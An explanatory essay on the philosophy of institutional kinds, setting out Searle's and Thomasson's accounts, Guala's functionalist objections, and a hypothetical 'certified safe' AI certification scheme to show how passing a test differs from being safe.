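# Creator authority over institutional kinds and the status of "certified safe" AI

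## What an institutional kind is and how one can be wrong about it

An institutional kind is a kind whose members exist only because a group accepts rules about what counts as one. Money, marriages, driving licences and safety certificates are all examples. Philosophers disagree about how far creating such a kind guarantees that people understand it, and the disagreement bears on the certification of AI systems.

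Suppose a regulator declares that any AI model that passes a certain set of tests is "safe", and developers, hospitals, insurers, courts and the public all accept the declaration. Could they all be wrong? If so, would they be wrong about whether a particular model passed the tests, or about whether models that pass do little harm?

In *Realism and Human Kinds*, Thomasson (2003) argues that people cannot be wholly wrong about the kinds that their own acceptance creates. She starts from John Searle's account of institutions, which also supplies most of the vocabulary. Francesco Guala replies to Thomasson that institutions have features their participants never notice.

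### Searle on institutional facts

In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle (1995) asks how there can be objective facts that are facts only by human agreement. He contrasts them with what he calls brute facts, such as the fact that the sun is 93 million miles from the earth. People need a language and a unit of length to state this distance, but it would exist without them. It is an institutional fact that a piece of paper is a five-dollar bill, because without the institution of money the paper would still exist but would not be a bill.

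Searle begins his account of how institutional facts arise with the human habit of assigning functions to things. A stone becomes a paperweight when somebody uses it to hold down paper. Assigning a function also sets a standard that the thing can fail to meet. In Searle's example, the function of a safety valve is to prevent explosions, even if the valve is so badly made that it prevents none. So we can't infer from a thing's function that it performs that function.

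People also assign functions together. A violinist in an orchestra plays her part as part of *our* playing the symphony, whereas two violinists who happen to practise the same piece in adjoining rooms are not playing together. Searle's contested view is that this "we" attitude is biologically basic and cannot be reduced to individual beliefs about other people's beliefs. Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, calls the view peculiar and sets it aside, on the ground that social kinds could depend on individual or on collective attitudes without much difference to their status. For most purposes, it is enough to use the less demanding notion of collective acceptance, which is a group's shared attitude of treating a rule or status as in force.

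In the cases that interest Searle, the group accepts a constitutive rule, which is a rule that makes an activity or a thing possible. The rules of chess are constitutive because without them people might push bits of wood around a board, but nobody would be playing chess. "Drive on the right", by contrast, regulates driving, which people could do (and did) without that rule. Constitutive rules typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C". In Searle's standard example, X is any bill that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing has issued, Y is money, and C is the United States.

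The Y in such a rule is usually a status with a function attached. Searle (2006) restates the idea in *Social Ontology* with a parable. A community builds a wall around its dwellings, and the wall keeps people out because it is hard to climb. It later decays into a line of stones that anybody could step over. If people still treat the line as a boundary they may not cross, it keeps them out only because they accept that the stones have a certain status. Searle calls a function that depends on such acceptance a status function. A banknote has one too, since it pays for groceries because people accept it as money, whereas a knife cuts because of its shape and hardness. The banknote's physical make-up matters only in minor ways, such as making it easy to carry and hard to forge.

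A driving licence has the same structure. Under a country's rules, a person who has passed the test and received a licence counts as a licensed driver there. The status carries what Searle calls deontic powers, meaning rights, duties, permissions and the like. The holder may drive on public roads, and the police may not fine her merely for doing so. Neither the status nor the plastic card makes her a better driver. Searle classes the card, along with wedding rings and police uniforms, as a status indicator, which people need because nothing in a person's appearance shows that she has the status.

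Institutional facts depend on people's attitudes, but they are not matters of opinion. Someone who denies that the note in his hand is a twenty-dollar bill, when it is one, is in Searle's words "simply mistaken". Nobody in this debate doubts that one person can be wrong about money in this way. The hard case is a community in which everyone holds the same belief and no one is better informed.

Some social kinds do not fit Searle's pattern. Khalidi, following Thomasson, gives the example of recessions. A recession requires people who buy, sell and hold beliefs about prices, but an economy can go through one even if nobody in it has the concept of a recession or accepts any rule about what counts as one. A kind is opaque if it can exist without anyone having beliefs about it, and transparent if it cannot. Money may be transparent, since it is hard to see how a society could have currency if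 nobody had thoughts about money.

### The kind and the instance

The question "What does it take to be money?" is about a kind, while "Is this note money?" is about an instance. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Searle often writes that something is money only if people think it is, which can be read as a claim about either the kind or the instance.

He applies this mainly to the kind, rather than to each instance of it. In an example that Khalidi reports, a ten-dollar bill falls from the printing press into a crack in the floorboards, and nobody ever sees it or thinks about it. It is still a ten-dollar bill, because people accept a general rule about bills from that press and this piece of paper satisfies the rule.

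In *The Construction of Social Reality*, an exchange with Searle about Searle's book, the philosopher Barry Smith describes the reverse case (Smith and Searle, 2003). A skilled forger floods Albania with fake dollars, and everyone there accepts them. Smith says the notes count as dollars in Albania but are not dollars, as an American bank would find at once. He concludes that Searle cannot explain being a dollar in terms of counting as one.

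Searle replies that genuine notes are genuine only because people have "preferred criteria" for what to count as a dollar, and that these criteria should prevail over what people actually do with a particular piece of paper. On this reply, the Albanian shopkeepers misapply a rule that still exists by acceptance. That seems right about forged notes, but the reply depends heavily on the word "preferred". Smith had also asked why the American bank's verdict should override the Albanian one, and whether that priority is itself just one more thing that people count as so. The answer may look obvious for dollars, but it is less obvious for a disputed border, another of Smith's examples.

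Mäki (2021), in *Reflections on the Ontology of Money*, distinguishes money as a universal from generic currencies and from particular tokens of money. He thinks Searle's account explains currencies and tokens better than it explains money itself. The rule about the Bureau's bills partly supports this view, because it determines what counts as an American banknote, but someone could know the rule without being able to say what money is.

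Some rules cover every instance that meets general conditions, while others also require people to accept each instance. Thomasson's example of the first is the dollar bill. Once people accept the general rule, every bill of the right pattern and origin is a dollar, even if nobody has seen it. A marriage also requires the couple, the official and the witnesses to accept that *these two* are getting married. Thomasson regards the difference as superficial because people accept general conditions in both cases, and one of the conditions for marriage is that the participants accept the particular union. Khalidi gives the difference more weight. A person is a permanent resident only if officials regard her as one, and Khalidi treats such statuses as a separate type of social kind. A certificate that requires an official signature looks more like permanent residence than like a dollar bill.

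### What realists say about gold

Thomasson contrasts institutional kinds with natural kinds such as gold, as realist philosophers understand them. She states the realist view in the following three principles about a kind K.

- Independence Principle: there could be things of kind K even if there were no mental states whatsoever.
- Ignorance Principle: each of the conditions that determine what it is to be a K could remain unknown to everyone.
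- Error Principle: any beliefs people hold, or principles they accept, about the nature of Ks could turn out to be massively wrong.

Gold satisfies all of them. It existed before there were minds. For most of history nobody knew that gold is the element with atomic number 79, and nobody would ever have known if chemistry had not developed. People could also have held a detailed theory of gold that was entirely false while still handling gold and talking about it. On the realist view, they can do this because "gold" picks out whatever has the same nature as certain samples, even if speakers have no idea what that nature is.

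Thomasson intends "could turn out" in the Error Principle in an epistemic sense. For all anybody knows, the accepted theory of gold is mistaken, because accepting it did nothing to make it true. The principle cannot mean that gold might have had a different nature, because if gold is the element with atomic number 79, it has that atomic number in every possible world where it exists.

Thomasson says that a kind has natural boundaries when both the Ignorance Principle and the Error Principle hold of it. Having natural boundaries is logically separate from being independent of minds. Kinds of mental state violate the Independence Principle, yet many philosophers think that a state's causal role makes it a belief or a pain, and everyone could be ignorant or wrong about that role. A kind with arbitrary boundaries can also be independent of minds. People can define a kind as stones that weigh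 between three and four kilograms, and stones on a lifeless planet will belong to it.

Mind-dependence alone therefore doesn't protect anyone from error. Banknotes depend on minds, as the Independence Principle shows, but so do beliefs and pains, and that doesn't determine how well people understand them. If the makers of an institution have any special protection, it must come from the particular way institutions depend on minds, which is through the acceptance of rules about what counts as what. Thomasson bases her argument on that feature, and Guala denies that it is enough to support her conclusion.

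### A certificate for AI models

The example from here on is an invented certification scheme. Everyone concerned accepts the rule that a model counts as "certified safe" if it gives no harmful output in 1,000 test requests and an accredited body signs the report. In Searle's formula, the model with its clean results and signed report is the X, "certified safe" is the Y, and the jurisdiction in which people accept the scheme is the C. The status carries deontic powers, such as permission to sell the model to hospitals.

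A scheme's pass conditions are the tests and paperwork it accepts as sufficient for its certificate. A system is *certified safe* when it counts as having met them. A system is *safe*, by contrast, if it poses no more than a tolerable risk of harm in actual use. People often blur the two in everyday talk, much as they say "she can drive" both of someone who has a licence and of someone who handles a car well.

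An error about the instance is the mistake of holding that a particular thing meets the accepted conditions when it does not. Imagine that the model's answer to request 612 contains working instructions for making a poison, but they are in a language that the reviewer reads badly, and he marks the answer harmless. The accredited body signs. Anyone who now believes that this model gave no harmful output in the 1,000 requests is wrong about the instance. The Albanian shopkeeper makes the same sort of mistake about his dollars, and so does a driving examiner who fails to notice that the candidate ran a red light. (Whether the signature gives the model the status anyway, until somebody withdraws it, is a separate question, just as one can ask whether the careless examiner's candidate is now a licensed driver.)

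An error about the rule is the belief that whatever meets the accepted conditions also has the property people adopted the rule to secure. This error can occur even if the reviewer has read every answer correctly. Suppose a model gives harmful output once in every 2,000 requests on average. If the requests are independent, the chance that it answers 1,000 of them without any harmful output is 0.9995 to the power of 1,000, or about 61%. If it passes such a test and the accredited body certifies it, a million similar requests a day would still produce around 500 harmful answers daily. If that risk is intolerable, someone who infers from the clean test that the model is safe is wrong about what passing guarantees, even though he is right that the model passed. Someone could make the same error by inferring that a person can drive safely at night because they passed a driving test that included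 no driving in the dark.

Someone makes an error about the rule when he believes that whatever meets the pass conditions is safe, as well as certified safe. He can know the pass conditions perfectly and still make this error. A clerk who thinks that the scheme requires only 500 test requests makes a different mistake. He is wrong about the pass conditions, and checking the scheme's documents would correct him. A regulator who announces that models which pass are "safe", without the word "certified", leaves it unclear whether the public is to accept that the models are safe or only that they are certified safe.

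## The case that creators cannot be wholly wrong

Chemists could in principle discover that everyone had been wrong about gold. But suppose the people of an island have always accepted cowry shells as money, and a visitor announces that the shells were never money there. It is hard to see what she could have discovered. She might show that some of the shells are plaster copies, or that the islanders would be richer if they traded in something else, but neither finding would support her claim. Thomasson, who uses cowry shells as one of her examples, explains why. The islanders made the shells money by accepting a rule that shells count as money, and that rule was never meant to describe what was already money there. Thomasson turns this thought into a short proof that depends almost entirely on its first premise.

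### The two dependence principles

For concrete things such as banknotes and shells, the premise is her Dependence Principle 1, or DP1. Let K be an institutional kind, and let C be a set of conditions (not a context, as in Searle's formula). Necessarily, a thing x is a K if and only if there is some C such that the group collectively accepts that whatever meets all the conditions in C is a K, and x meets all of them. With □ for "necessarily" and A(…) for "the group collectively accepts that …", this becomes:

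DP1: □∀x [Kx ↔ ∃C (A(∀y(Cy → Ky)) ∧ Cx)]

The "if" half of DP1 implies that anything meeting the conditions a group accepts as sufficient for being a K is a K, and the "only if" half implies that there are no Ks unless someone accepts such conditions.

DP1 is a claim about what it is to be money or a licence, not about what caused either to exist. People can jointly cause things that aren't institutional. Thomasson's *Social Entities*, a later handbook chapter, gives the example of Mount Trashmore, a hill that city workers made by covering an old landfill. Making this hill took a shared plan, but it makes sense to think of a hill that nobody planned. She thinks it makes no sense to suppose that money could exist without any collective attitudes.

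The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that nobody can give sufficient conditions for being a contract, because courts rely on precedent and because a signed contract can still fail, for instance if somebody signed under duress. Thomasson replies that people can accept a sufficient condition that includes the exceptions and precedents. Roughly, something is a contract if judges following certain rules would regard it as one. Similarly, if developers in the certification scheme could lose a certificate by hiding test results, C would include the condition that the developer hid nothing.

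DP1 applies only where an existing object gains a status. A law is not a sheet of paper with a special status, since it can remain in force after the paper has burned, and a company is not identical with its founder, its board or its registration documents. For abstract things like these, Thomasson has a second principle. Necessarily, there is a K if and only if there is some C such that the group collectively accepts that if all the conditions in C hold, there is a K, and they do all hold. If "C holds" is short for "all the conditions in C hold", the principle is:

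DP2: □[∃x Kx ↔ ∃C (A(C holds → ∃x Kx) ∧ C holds)]

Americans, for example, accept that if Congress passes a bill and the president signs it, there is a new law. (Strictly, DP2 guarantees only that there is at least one K. To get a particular law out of a particular vote, one has to choose a narrow K, such as "law that arose from this bill".)

### From acceptance to freedom from error

The derivation for concrete things uses the "if" half of DP1.

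1. Assume that the group collectively accepts that whatever meets all the conditions in C is a K.
2. Assume that some thing, *a*, meets all the conditions in C.
3. Then there is a set of conditions, namely C, that the group accepts as sufficient for being a K and that *a* meets.
4. By DP1, *a* is a K.
5. The reasoning would be the same for any other thing that meets C. So whatever meets all the conditions in C is a K.

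Nothing here depends on which conditions C contains, and DP1 is supposed to hold necessarily. The result is therefore general, and Thomasson calls it Epistemological Principle 1:

EP1: □∀C [A(∀y(Cy → Ky)) → ∀x(Cx → Kx)]

If a group collectively accepts certain conditions as sufficient for being a K, then those conditions are sufficient. The group therefore cannot be massively wrong about them, which contradicts the Error Principle.

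The Ignorance Principle fails because of the other half of DP1. If there is at least one K, then the group accepts some conditions as sufficient for being a K, and by EP1 they are sufficient. So the group accepts at least one truth about what makes something a K. On this account, an institutional kind, unlike gold, cannot have members while nobody knows anything about what makes something a member.

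The same steps lead from DP2 to a matching principle for abstract things:

EP2: □∀C [A(C holds → ∃y Ky) → (C holds → ∃x Kx)]

If a group accepts that certain conditions are enough for there to be a K, and those conditions hold, then there is a K. So legislators who follow the accepted procedure can't later discover that it was never a way of making law.

The logic is simple, so a critic has little choice but to reject the dependence principles themselves, as Guala does. Thomasson also addresses two smaller worries.

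A realist might say that we have equally secure beliefs about gold, such as that its nature is whatever experts will eventually say it is. Thomasson answers that the experts could still be wrong, because they describe gold and don't determine its nature. If the realist replies that nobody who got it wrong would be a real expert, the belief is secure only because it has become a tautology.

The other worry is that people seldom have a rule in mind when they use money. They just accept some things as payment and refuse others. Thomasson grants this and says she could restate her point in terms of practices. A community can be massively mistaken in treating whales as fish, but not in treating cowry shells as money. This seems a reasonable answer, though it is often less clear from a practice than from an explicit rule exactly what people have accepted.

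### Cowry shells and certificates

On the island, K is money and C has one member, the condition of being a whole cowry shell. The islanders accept that every whole cowry shell is money. A shell at the bottom of a forgotten jar is whole, so it meets a condition they accept as sufficient, and by DP1 it is money. The same is true of every other whole shell, so the islanders are right that being a whole cowry shell is enough to be money there.

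Suppose we know that there is money on the island but not what it is. By the "only if" half of DP1, the islanders must accept some condition as sufficient for being money. Before they accepted any such condition, there were shells on the beach but no money. Anyone who takes the plaster copies for money is mistaken despite EP1, even if the copies could fool the whole island, because they don't meet C.

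In the certification scheme, K is "certified safe". The two conditions in C are that the model gave no harmful output in the 1,000 test requests and that the accredited body signed the report. Regulators, developers, hospitals and the public accept that any model that meets both conditions is certified safe. Suppose a hospital buys a model that meets both. By DP1, that model is certified safe because it meets a set of conditions that the group accepts as sufficient, and the same holds for any other model that meets them. So nobody can discover that the two conditions were never enough for certification. A statistician may say that 1,000 requests are too few and that the scheme should use 10,000, but she is then recommending a different rule. If people adopt it, a different C will be sufficient from then on.

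The "only if" half applies here too, so if even one model is certified safe, the group accepts some sufficient condition for being certified safe. If the certificate remains in force after somebody loses the signed report, it is an abstract thing like a law, so EP2 applies. People accept that a certificate exists once the body has signed and registered a clean report, so one exists when the body does this.

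The derivation would not work with "safe" in place of "certified safe". DP1 is true only of kinds whose members exist through acceptance, and no one can make a model's answers harmless by accepting a rule about them.

### Where the protection stops

Thomasson sets several limits on her result. The most important for the logic is that only conditions accepted as *sufficient* are safe from error. Suppose the islanders also all believe that nothing can be money unless the sea god made it. If there is no sea god, their shells are still money by EP1, so their belief about what money requires is false. Under DP1, a thing becomes a K by meeting some set of conditions that the group accepts as sufficient, whatever else the group thinks all Ks must be like.

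Groups can be right about the requirements they enforce, but this is no objection, because those requirements are already part of C. The islanders, for instance, are surely right that a shell has to be whole, since they accept only *whole* shells as money. People can still be wrong about requirements that they believe in but leave out of the rule they go by. For example, they may believe that something is money only if gold backs it. Franda, in *Social Kinds, Social Objects, and Vague Boundaries*, reports Guala's complaint that Thomasson makes Searle sound more of an infallibilist than he is, because Searle says that people can be wrong about precisely this. The complaint may be fair as a reading of Searle, but it doesn't undermine EP1, because "only if gold backs it" states a necessary condition.

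People may also be wrong about why their institutions exist. DP1 and DP2 are truths about institutional kinds, and a society may accept neither. Its members may think that God appointed their king, when he is king only because they accept him or a rule that makes him king. Thomasson points out that societies often develop such stories to justify their institutions, and that social critics can do useful work by exposing them.

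EP1 is about what a group accepts collectively, so a single islander may not know the rule about shells, just as the clerk who thinks that the certification scheme requires only 500 test requests does not know the pass conditions. Thomasson thinks that a group accepts a rule only if most of its members do, but she leaves open exactly how individual and collective acceptance are related. Even a member who knows that cowry shells are money may not know that this depends on any collective acceptance.

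Outsiders have no protection against being wholly wrong. A foreign regulator studying the scheme could be wrong about every one of its pass conditions. She would have to discover them by investigation, much as chemists discovered the nature of gold, although the scheme, unlike gold, exists only because somebody accepts it.

The protection also ends when acceptance ends, which is why Thomasson states her principles in the present tense. If the islanders switched from cowry shells to pieces of gold, shells would stop being money. Shells would still have been money in the past, but this would be an ordinary historical fact that everybody alive could be mistaken about. Similarly, if the certification scheme moves to 10,000 requests next year, its users will have no special authority about the old pass conditions.

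Even while a rule is in force, a group may not know what satisfies it. Suppose people accept that whoever pulls the sword from the stone is their king. In an example that Thomasson takes from Searle, a passing foreigner pulls it out while nobody is looking. They now have a king and don't know it. (The case is different if people accept a status for one particular thing, for example that *this* river is their boundary. They can't then be unaware that the river has the status.)

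Finally, causes and effects remain open to discovery. Thomasson observes that social scientists ask how the printing press affected the growth of religion in Europe, or how much the rifle contributed to military dominance, but rarely ask what makes something a dollar bill. She mentions Marxist and feminist claims that practices involving money and the division of labour oppress people in ways that nobody intended or noticed. Accepting a rule about money can't settle whether such claims are true. If a ship unloaded a million cowry shells on the island, prices would presumably rise whether or not the islanders expected it. Similarly, finding out whether hospitals harm fewer patients when they buy certified models requires counting injuries.

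After all these limits, "not wholly wrong" is a great deal weaker than "never wrong". If the islanders were never wrong about money, then anything they all believed about it would be true. Imagine instead that they hold just these five beliefs:

- every whole cowry shell is money on the island;
- the sea god made the shells money;
- nothing but shells has ever been money anywhere;
- their ancestors used shells as money from the beginning of time;
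- everyone would be twice as rich if everyone had twice as many shells.

EP1 guarantees that the first belief is true but allows the other four to be false. The guaranteed belief is also rather limited, since it is about which things count as money there. On Mäki's distinction, that makes it a belief about a particular currency, not about money itself. Guala's term "infallibilism" covers even this modest view, because there is still something participants cannot be wrong about.

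### Transparent and opaque kinds

Thomasson's argument does not cover opaque kinds, such as recessions and racism. A recession can exist without anyone having thoughts about recessions. Racism requires that some people hold others in contempt because of the group they belong to, but neither those people nor their victims need the concept of racism. Institutional kinds are transparent by the "only if" half of DP1, since nothing is money unless people accept something about money. Thomasson also counts artifacts such as cups as transparent, but on the basis of a separate principle about what their makers have in mind.

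Searle overlooked opaque kinds. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, he claims that all social concepts are self-referential, so nothing falls under them unless people regard it, or things like it, as doing so. Thomasson argues that this conflicts with Searle's own definition of a social fact as any fact that involves collective intentionality. A group's bigotry can be a social fact by this definition, yet a group can be bigoted without anyone believing that it is.

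According to Khalidi, Searle later accepted, by 2010, that recessions can exist without attitudes towards them, and called them "systematic fallouts" of facts that do need such attitudes. He did not accept the same about racism, arguing that racists assign other people a deontic status, which can exist only if somebody represents it. Khalidi replies, rightly it seems, that racists would have to represent race, not racism. He goes on to make opaque kinds the first of his three types of social kinds.

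Opaque kinds often arise as by-products of institutions. Thomasson's example is gender bias in the workplace. Every hiring and promotion takes place under accepted rules about what counts as a hiring or a promotion, but these decisions can add up to a biased system that nobody set out to create and nobody has a word for. Certificates could produce a similar pattern if each hospital that buys certified models lets its doctors spend a little less time checking the answers. The purchases and certificates all involve accepted rules, but no one has accepted a rule about the overall decline in checking, and perhaps no one has noticed it. DP1 is not true of such a pattern, so EP1 does not imply that the people who produce it have any special insight into it. In *Nonideal Social Ontology*, Burman treats the ability to account for opaque facts as one difference between newer theories of society and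 those built on collective intentionality.

Franda objects that the examples of recession and racism confuse kinds with their instances. In a companion paper that Franda quotes, Thomasson writes that recessions, like electrons, could exist before anyone had a concept of them. Franda replies that a particular recession is an event that may well happen unnoticed, but that this does not establish that the *boundary* between recessions and other downturns exists independently of how people classify them. He adds that the boundary is vague, which he thinks puts Thomasson in a difficult position. She must say either that the vagueness is in the world itself, which many philosophers find hard to accept, or that the real kinds have sharp boundaries that social scientists have yet to find.

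The objection has some force against the claim that recessions have natural boundaries, as gold does. It has much less force against the contrast between recessions and money, because that contrast already holds for individual cases. A slump could occur in a country where nobody had ever thought about slumps, but no shell on the island could have been money if nobody there had accepted anything as money.

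### Does the view make institutional kinds unreal?

Institutional kinds fail all three of the principles by which Thomasson defines realism about a kind, which can make it sound as if money is not quite real. In *Against Social Kind Anti-Realism*, Mason (2020) attributes to Thomasson the view that institutional kinds are unreal because of how they depend on minds. Mason thinks that anyone who holds such a view must identify a relation by which social kinds depend on mental states and explain why a kind that stands in this relation is unreal. She argues that no one has done both.

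The relation Mason finds in Thomasson is roughly the "only if" half of DP1, that something is a K only if people collectively accept some conditions as sufficient for being a K. She replies that one thing can accompany another in every possible world without depending on it. If numbers exist necessarily, then marriages exist only if the number two does, but marriage doesn't depend on the number two. A stronger claim is that a shell is money *in virtue of* what people accept. Mason allows that this describes a kind of dependence, but it gives us no reason to call anything unreal. A woman knows that Sacramento is the capital of California partly in virtue of believing it, and nobody infers that her belief is unreal.

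None of this damages EP1. The derivation only needs DP1 to be necessarily true, whether or not the connection it describes is one of dependence. Thomasson does need dependence for her *explanation* of why people can't be wrong, which is that their acceptance makes the conditions sufficient. The "in virtue of" reading supplies that dependence, and Mason's only complaint about this reading is that it doesn't make money unreal.

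Another of Mason's arguments is more troublesome. She agrees that convention determines whether anything is money and which objects are, but denies that it determines what money *is*. She takes money to be a commonly used medium of exchange and a measure and store of value. If people used the word "money" for whatever is yellow, they would be talking about a different kind under the same name, not giving money a new nature. If this is correct, the islanders can learn from their guaranteed truth which things on the island are money, but nothing about the nature of money. Thomasson would then be overstating her result when she writes that accepted principles help to constitute "the nature of the kind". EP1 would still stand, since it concerns only what suffices for being a K.

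The charge of unreality is harder to sustain. As Mason acknowledges in a note, Thomasson explicitly distinguishes denying realism about a kind from denying that the kind has members. Mason considers whether "unreal" might mean non-existent, or not fundamental, or such that statements about the thing are neither true nor false. She concludes that nobody in this debate means any of these. They all count water as real, for example, though it isn't fundamental. If "real" means "independent of minds", she says, it is uncontroversial that social kinds are not real. But this is close to what Thomasson does mean, apart from her additional point about natural boundaries, so their disagreement looks largely verbal. In Franda's terms, Thomasson is a realist about the existence of money but not about the naturalness of its boundaries. Mason doesn't claim that social kinds are real, only that their dependence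 on minds is no reason to think they aren't.

Thomasson answers that institutional things depend partly on real acts, such as printing and signing, so they are neither phantasms nor mere mental constructions. A banknote's weight and the way it burns don't depend on what anybody believes about it. In her handbook chapter, Thomasson adds that even a whole society can't wish institutional facts away. If people accept a rule that anyone convicted of three crimes counts as sentenced to life in prison, and later regret how full the prisons are, regretting it doesn't release anyone. They have to change the rule or the number of people who commit a third crime. Likewise, if the public came to regret a model's certificate, the model would remain certified safe as long as people still accepted the scheme and the model still met its conditions.

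## The functionalist reply that institutions have hidden features

Imagine that everyone on the cowry island still agrees that whole shells are money, but nobody has traded a fish or a day's work for one in years. The islanders pay each other in dried tobacco, which they consider handy to swap but not money. The shells are money under Thomasson's EP1, because they meet a condition that the islanders accept as sufficient. A functionalist about institutions, who defines an institutional kind by what its members do in social life, would say that the islanders are wrong, because tobacco now functions as money there instead of shells.

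In *Infallibilism and Human Kinds*, Guala (2010) argues that infallibilism does not follow from the theory of collective intentionality on which it supposedly rests, and that it fails to explain how money exists. Vooys and Dick report one of his arguments in *Money and Mental Contents*. People might collectively believe that something is money even though it fails to function as money, in which case their acceptance was not enough to create the institution. Vooys and Dick set this argument aside because Searle never claims that acceptance is enough. But Thomasson's DP1 implies something close to that claim, so such a case challenges the premise of her proof.

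### Institutions as rules in equilibrium

Guala sets out the theory behind this challenge in his book *Understanding Institutions* (2016). In *Précis of Understanding Institutions*, he points out that many official rules have no effect on what people do. He repeats a saying that traffic lights are regulation in Milan, a suggestion in Rome and decoration in Naples. The written rules are the same in all three cities, so something else must explain why drivers obey them in some places and not others. Guala argues that a rule works only if people have a motive to follow it, given what they expect others to do.

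Game theorists call a combination of actions an equilibrium if nobody can do better by changing only her own action. Suppose each seller on the island can take payment in shells or in tobacco, and a payment is useful to her only if the next seller will take it too. She does best by taking whichever one the others take, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to take tobacco, and another for everyone to take shells. Whichever equilibrium the islanders have reached tends to last. According to Guala, an institution is a set of rules in equilibrium, meaning rules that people are motivated to follow. He treats rights and duties as costs that alter these motives, as when a fine adds a financial penalty for ignoring a red light.

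People often need a signal, such as a traffic light or a central bank's mark on a note, to arrive at the same equilibrium. *Understanding Institutions without Collective Acceptance?* (Mäkelä, Hakli and Amadae 2018) quotes a 2014 article in which Guala argues that the mark spares shoppers a long inspection but does not make the note money. The note is money because people will take it as payment and expect others to do the same. Anyone who thinks the mark makes it money has confused a coordination device with the actions and expectations it coordinates.

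Guala borrows an argument from the philosopher Frank Hindriks that Searle's constitutive rules merely introduce names, and so do much less than Searle thought. For example, the rule that bills from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing count as money can be rewritten as a condition with instructions: "if the Bureau has issued a bill, use it to buy things or save it for later". This loses only the convenient word "money". If Guala is right, EP1 at best guarantees that the islanders know which objects carry the local signal, which they could know without understanding what the signal is for.

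### The charge against acceptance theories

Guala accepts that institutions depend causally on what people think. For example, sellers take banknotes because they believe other sellers will. The philosopher Ian Hacking described "interactive" kinds of people, such as those with a particular diagnosis, who change their behaviour because of how others classify them. Guala considers these kinds as real as any in nature, since scientists can study them and draw inductive inferences about them.

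He thinks that acceptance theorists are committed to a dependence that isn't causal. Mäkelä and colleagues give his formulation of it, in which A(…) again means that the group collectively accepts something:

□[X is K → A(X is K)]

In words, it is necessary that if something is a K, the group accepts that it is a K. Guala argues that anyone who says this must give up either realism about institutions or what the philosopher Richard Boyd called the principle of metaphysical innocence. Boyd's principle is that adopting a theory or classification affects the causal structure of the world only through ordinary causal mechanisms, of the sort the sciences study. If a government reclassified whales as fish, the number of whales might fall, but only because the new label changed what fishermen did. Acceptance would violate the principle if it gave shells new powers without working through anyone's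 behaviour.

Mäkelä and colleagues set out the whole argument in five steps. In these steps, "ontologically" refers to what the thing is rather than what caused it.

1. Real kinds are ontologically independent of our representations.
2. Science can study only real kinds.
3. Institutional kinds depend ontologically on our representations.
4. So institutional kinds are not real kinds.
5. So science cannot study institutional kinds.

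Since economists and anthropologists do study institutions, Guala rejects the third step and with it the theories that imply it.

His formula, like the "only if" half of DP1, does not imply infallibilism by itself. Someone could endorse it and still deny that the idle shells are money, by treating acceptance as necessary but not sufficient.

The formula is also too strong for single objects. A ten-dollar bill that fell through the floorboards is still a ten-dollar bill, even though nobody has ever accepted anything about it. Guala also considers a more general version, on which people accept a condition for being a K and X meets it. *Epstein on Anchors and Grounds* describes this version in the philosopher Brian Epstein's terms. The fact that the Bureau issued the bill *grounds* the fact that it is money. People's acceptance of the rule *anchors* this, which means that it explains why being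 issued by the Bureau makes a bill money.

Guala also denies that institutions need a collective attitude. Vooys and Dick report his example of apartheid, which did not rest on any agreement between black and white South Africans, because its point was to deny that they belonged to one community. This is a good objection to the view that an institution requires a joint intention among everyone who lives under it. It is less effective against DP1, since the officials who ran apartheid accepted rules about who counted as white.

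### Functions nobody has noticed

If function determines the nature of an institution, as Guala holds, then people who use money every day might be ignorant of part of its nature. Guala gives his most developed reason to expect this in *Social Kinds* (2023). He begins with the sceptical argument that shells, silver coins and bank records are physically so different that it would be a miracle if they had anything in common besides the function that makes them all money. He answers that many institutions have several functions, which affect one another. Money, for example, serves as a medium of exchange, a store of value and a unit of account. A currency that lost half its value overnight would be a poor store of value, so people would soon be reluctant to take it in exchange.

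Guala's main example is Gresham's law, that bad money tends to drive out good. If two silver coins have the same legal value but somebody has clipped silver from the edge of one, either will buy the same loaf. A person who has both will therefore spend the clipped coin and save the full one, and if most people do this, the full coins go out of circulation. Untutored intuition, he says, suggests that people would use the more valuable coin more. The law has many exceptions, for instance where a coin's legal value is uncertain, but it applies to all sorts of currencies in societies with no shared history, because the conflict between spending and saving arises in all of them.

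Guala finds the same structure in matrilineal kinship, where people trace descent through the mother. These systems make up 20 to 25 per cent of recorded kinship systems. They arose independently in different parts of the world, yet they tend to have high divorce rates. In the explanation Guala favours, families under threat of attack gain allies if husbands move in with their wives' kin. But a husband's land and his sisters' children, who will inherit it, are back where he was born, so he keeps returning there and many marriages end. The explanation assumes that men handle politics, which may be too crude. But if the explanation is even roughly correct, people could live under these rules for centuries without seeing any connection between defence and divorce.

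In a note, Guala adds that nobody should take the usual lists of functions as complete, because scientists keep finding new functions and new relations between them. The strongest version of his view combines this point with his claim that function determines nature. Money might then have a function that no one has yet identified, and that function would be part of what money is, much as having a certain atomic number is part of what gold is.

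People can also be wrong about the rules they follow. The philosopher Sally Haslanger distinguishes the *manifest* concept, which people profess and think they apply, from the *operative* concept, which their practice follows. Suppose all the islanders say that only whole shells are money, but every seller accepts slightly chipped ones without comment. Their operative concept therefore includes slightly chipped shells, though their manifest concept doesn't. Thomasson is willing to restate her view in terms of practices. That version would protect the operative concept, so all the islanders could be wrong when they say what they count as money. This is a substantial concession, but it doesn't make her a functionalist, because what the sellers accept still determines the operative concept, whatever the effects of accepting it.

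(Haslanger also argues that we should sometimes ask which concept would best serve our aims. Guala rejects the related proposal that an institution's identity depends on the rules people ought to follow, because he thinks it incompatible with realism.)

### Five ways of blocking the argument

Mäkelä and colleagues consider five replies on behalf of acceptance theorists, and work out two of them in detail.

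One reply is to deny Boyd's principle of metaphysical innocence. Guala knows of nobody who has seriously attempted this, and it seems unnecessary, because the dependence Thomasson has in mind is logical, not causal. A woman becomes an aunt the moment her sister gives birth on another continent, before any news can reach her, and nobody finds this magical. Similarly, a shell in a forgotten jar can become money when the islanders accept a rule, but nobody can buy fish with it until someone finds it and offers it to a seller who believes that others will take it. As money, it has effects only through such beliefs, as Boyd's principle requires.

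A more promising reply is to reject Guala's formula because it confuses money in general with the money of a particular society. Let K_G mean "money in group G". What acceptance theorists need for a single society is

□∀x [K_G x → A_G(K_G x)]

and for money in general it is

□∀x [Kx → ∃g A_g(K_g x)]

The second formula means that if anything is money, some group accepts it as money *for that group*. The general kind K appears on the left, but the attitude on the right is only about the local kind K_g. So the islanders need a view about which things are money on the island, but it can be very crude, such as that you can buy things with shells. They could be quite wrong about what makes something money in the economist's sense.

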